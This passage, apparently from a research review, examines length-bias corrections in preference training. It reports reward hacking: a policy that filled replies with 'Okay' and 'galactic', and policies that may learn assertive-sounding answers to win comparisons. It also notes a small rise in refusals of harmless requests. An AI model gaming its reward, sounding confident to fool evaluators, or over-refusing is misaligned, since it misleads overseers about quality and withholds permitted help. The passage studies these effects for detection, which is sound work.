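| Uncorrelated | Longer answers worse | Success: quality rises and confidence stays the same |
| Correlated | Longer answers worse | Contaminated success: quality rises but confidence changes |
| Correlated | Longer answers better | Harmful substitution: quality falls and confidence changes |
| Uncorrelated | Longer answers better | Overcorrection: quality falls and confidence stays the same |

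Adding more test questions or a separate section on confidence wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the model the developer is going to train.

The theorem shows only that test scores can fail to separate these cases. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench predicted how well the resulting policies performed (rank correlation 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO). Developers can learn something from such a benchmark, but they shouldn't rely on it alone.

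According to a second theorem, a developer can identify which of the four outcomes occurred by optimising one policy against the original reward and another against the corrected one, then comparing their answers. The comparison must cover true quality and every irrelevant feature on a stated list. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two different starting models. They also suggest applying the correction at partial strength if quality falls. The full correction was too strong if some weaker version improves the answers, and otherwise it removed something useful.

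This second result is harder to apply to research writing because it depends on the developer being able to measure true quality. An answer key is enough for trivia, but judging whether a synthesis weighs two conflicting papers correctly takes an expert. The list of features is also a limitation, since a policy could start exploiting a feature that is not on the list.

### What 30 studies measured

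Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training, including most of the length corrections above. None reported enough evidence to establish a clean success.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but other features went largely unmeasured | 12 |
| No clear measurement of the correction's effect on the policy's answers | 13 |

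The first group includes the two methods in the retest, both of which had looked good in their original papers, and Park and colleagues' length penalty for DPO. In one summarisation setting, the penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45%. Park and colleagues called this drop not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is. The other two works contain tests of balanced preference pairs. When Bu and colleagues trained a policy on such pairs, its answers shrank from 198 tokens to 125, and GPT-4o preferred them in only 25% of comparisons, while it preferred the ordinary policy's answers in 45%.

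The 12 favourable studies deserve more weight than "not certified" suggests. Zhao, Cai and colleagues shortened answers and raised length-controlled win rates in all seven settings they tested, which covered four ways of using the reward. Kim and colleagues nearly doubled their policy's length-controlled win rate, also with shorter answers. Hidden losses are unlikely to have cancelled all these gains.

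Still, none of the 30 works measured how confident the trained policy's answers sounded. That is a serious gap, because a preference test may not catch overconfidence. According to research that Lamparth and colleagues cite, people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. A policy that had learned to sound confident instead of writing longer answers could therefore win more comparisons because of that change. One of the favourable studies tracked a different side effect, refusals of harmless requests, and found a minor increase of 0.1 to 0.7 points.

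### Larger models and longer writing

Tests on larger models and longer outputs have had mixed results. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write counselling replies and short stories. When they used the reward model alone, reward scores kept rising while results on separate benchmarks peaked and then declined. By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

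They then had a second language model read samples of the policy's answers every five steps, look for bad habits that the reward seemed to favour, and write penalties for them. The penalties changed as the policy changed. Near the end of training, the story benchmark score averaged 60.8 with this method and 56.0 without it. Retraining the reward model on the habits they had found did not prevent reward hacking.

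The results from Baldo and colleagues support the main argument about substitution, although their study wasn't about correcting for length. Fixing a list of known faults in advance wasn't enough, but repeatedly checking the policy's own answers helped. This suggests that a developer can keep up with new faults as they appear, provided the second model recognises them. A repeated opening word is easy to spot, but only someone who knows the source would notice that a literature synthesis had left out a qualification.

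Penalizing long reasoning lowered a model's accuracy in one study and had fairly harmless effects in another. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning with a rubric reward raised a model's accuracy from 22.8% to 24.6% on CL-bench, a test of learning from material in the prompt. With an added penalty for reasoning beyond 8,000 tokens, the training instead lowered accuracy to 20.9%. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a post on the forum LessWrong about experiments by Luc Feron and a colleague, describes some shortcuts but nothing very worrying after two small models were trained on mathematics with a length penalty. On one test, the models' written reasoning became a more faithful account of how they had reached their answers.

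These penalties applied to reasoning, which readers of a report may never see, so they are weak evidence about shortening the report itself. They do suggest that the form of the penalty matters. Subtracting a fixed amount per token can reward a very short bad answer, and *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proposes instead rescaling each answer's reward relative to others in its group. The medical experiment with a halved length limit is closer to shortening a report, and its shorter answers were hardly more appropriate.

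*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on research reports. It contains 866 reports, mostly between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long, compared by people who have PhDs or are studying for them. The reports in each comparison are close in length, so a reward model can't do well just by choosing the longest. But the test set is fixed, and a good score wouldn't show what a policy trained on that reward model would write. To find out, a developer would have to train such a policy and have experts check its reports for length, lost qualifications and unsupported confidence.
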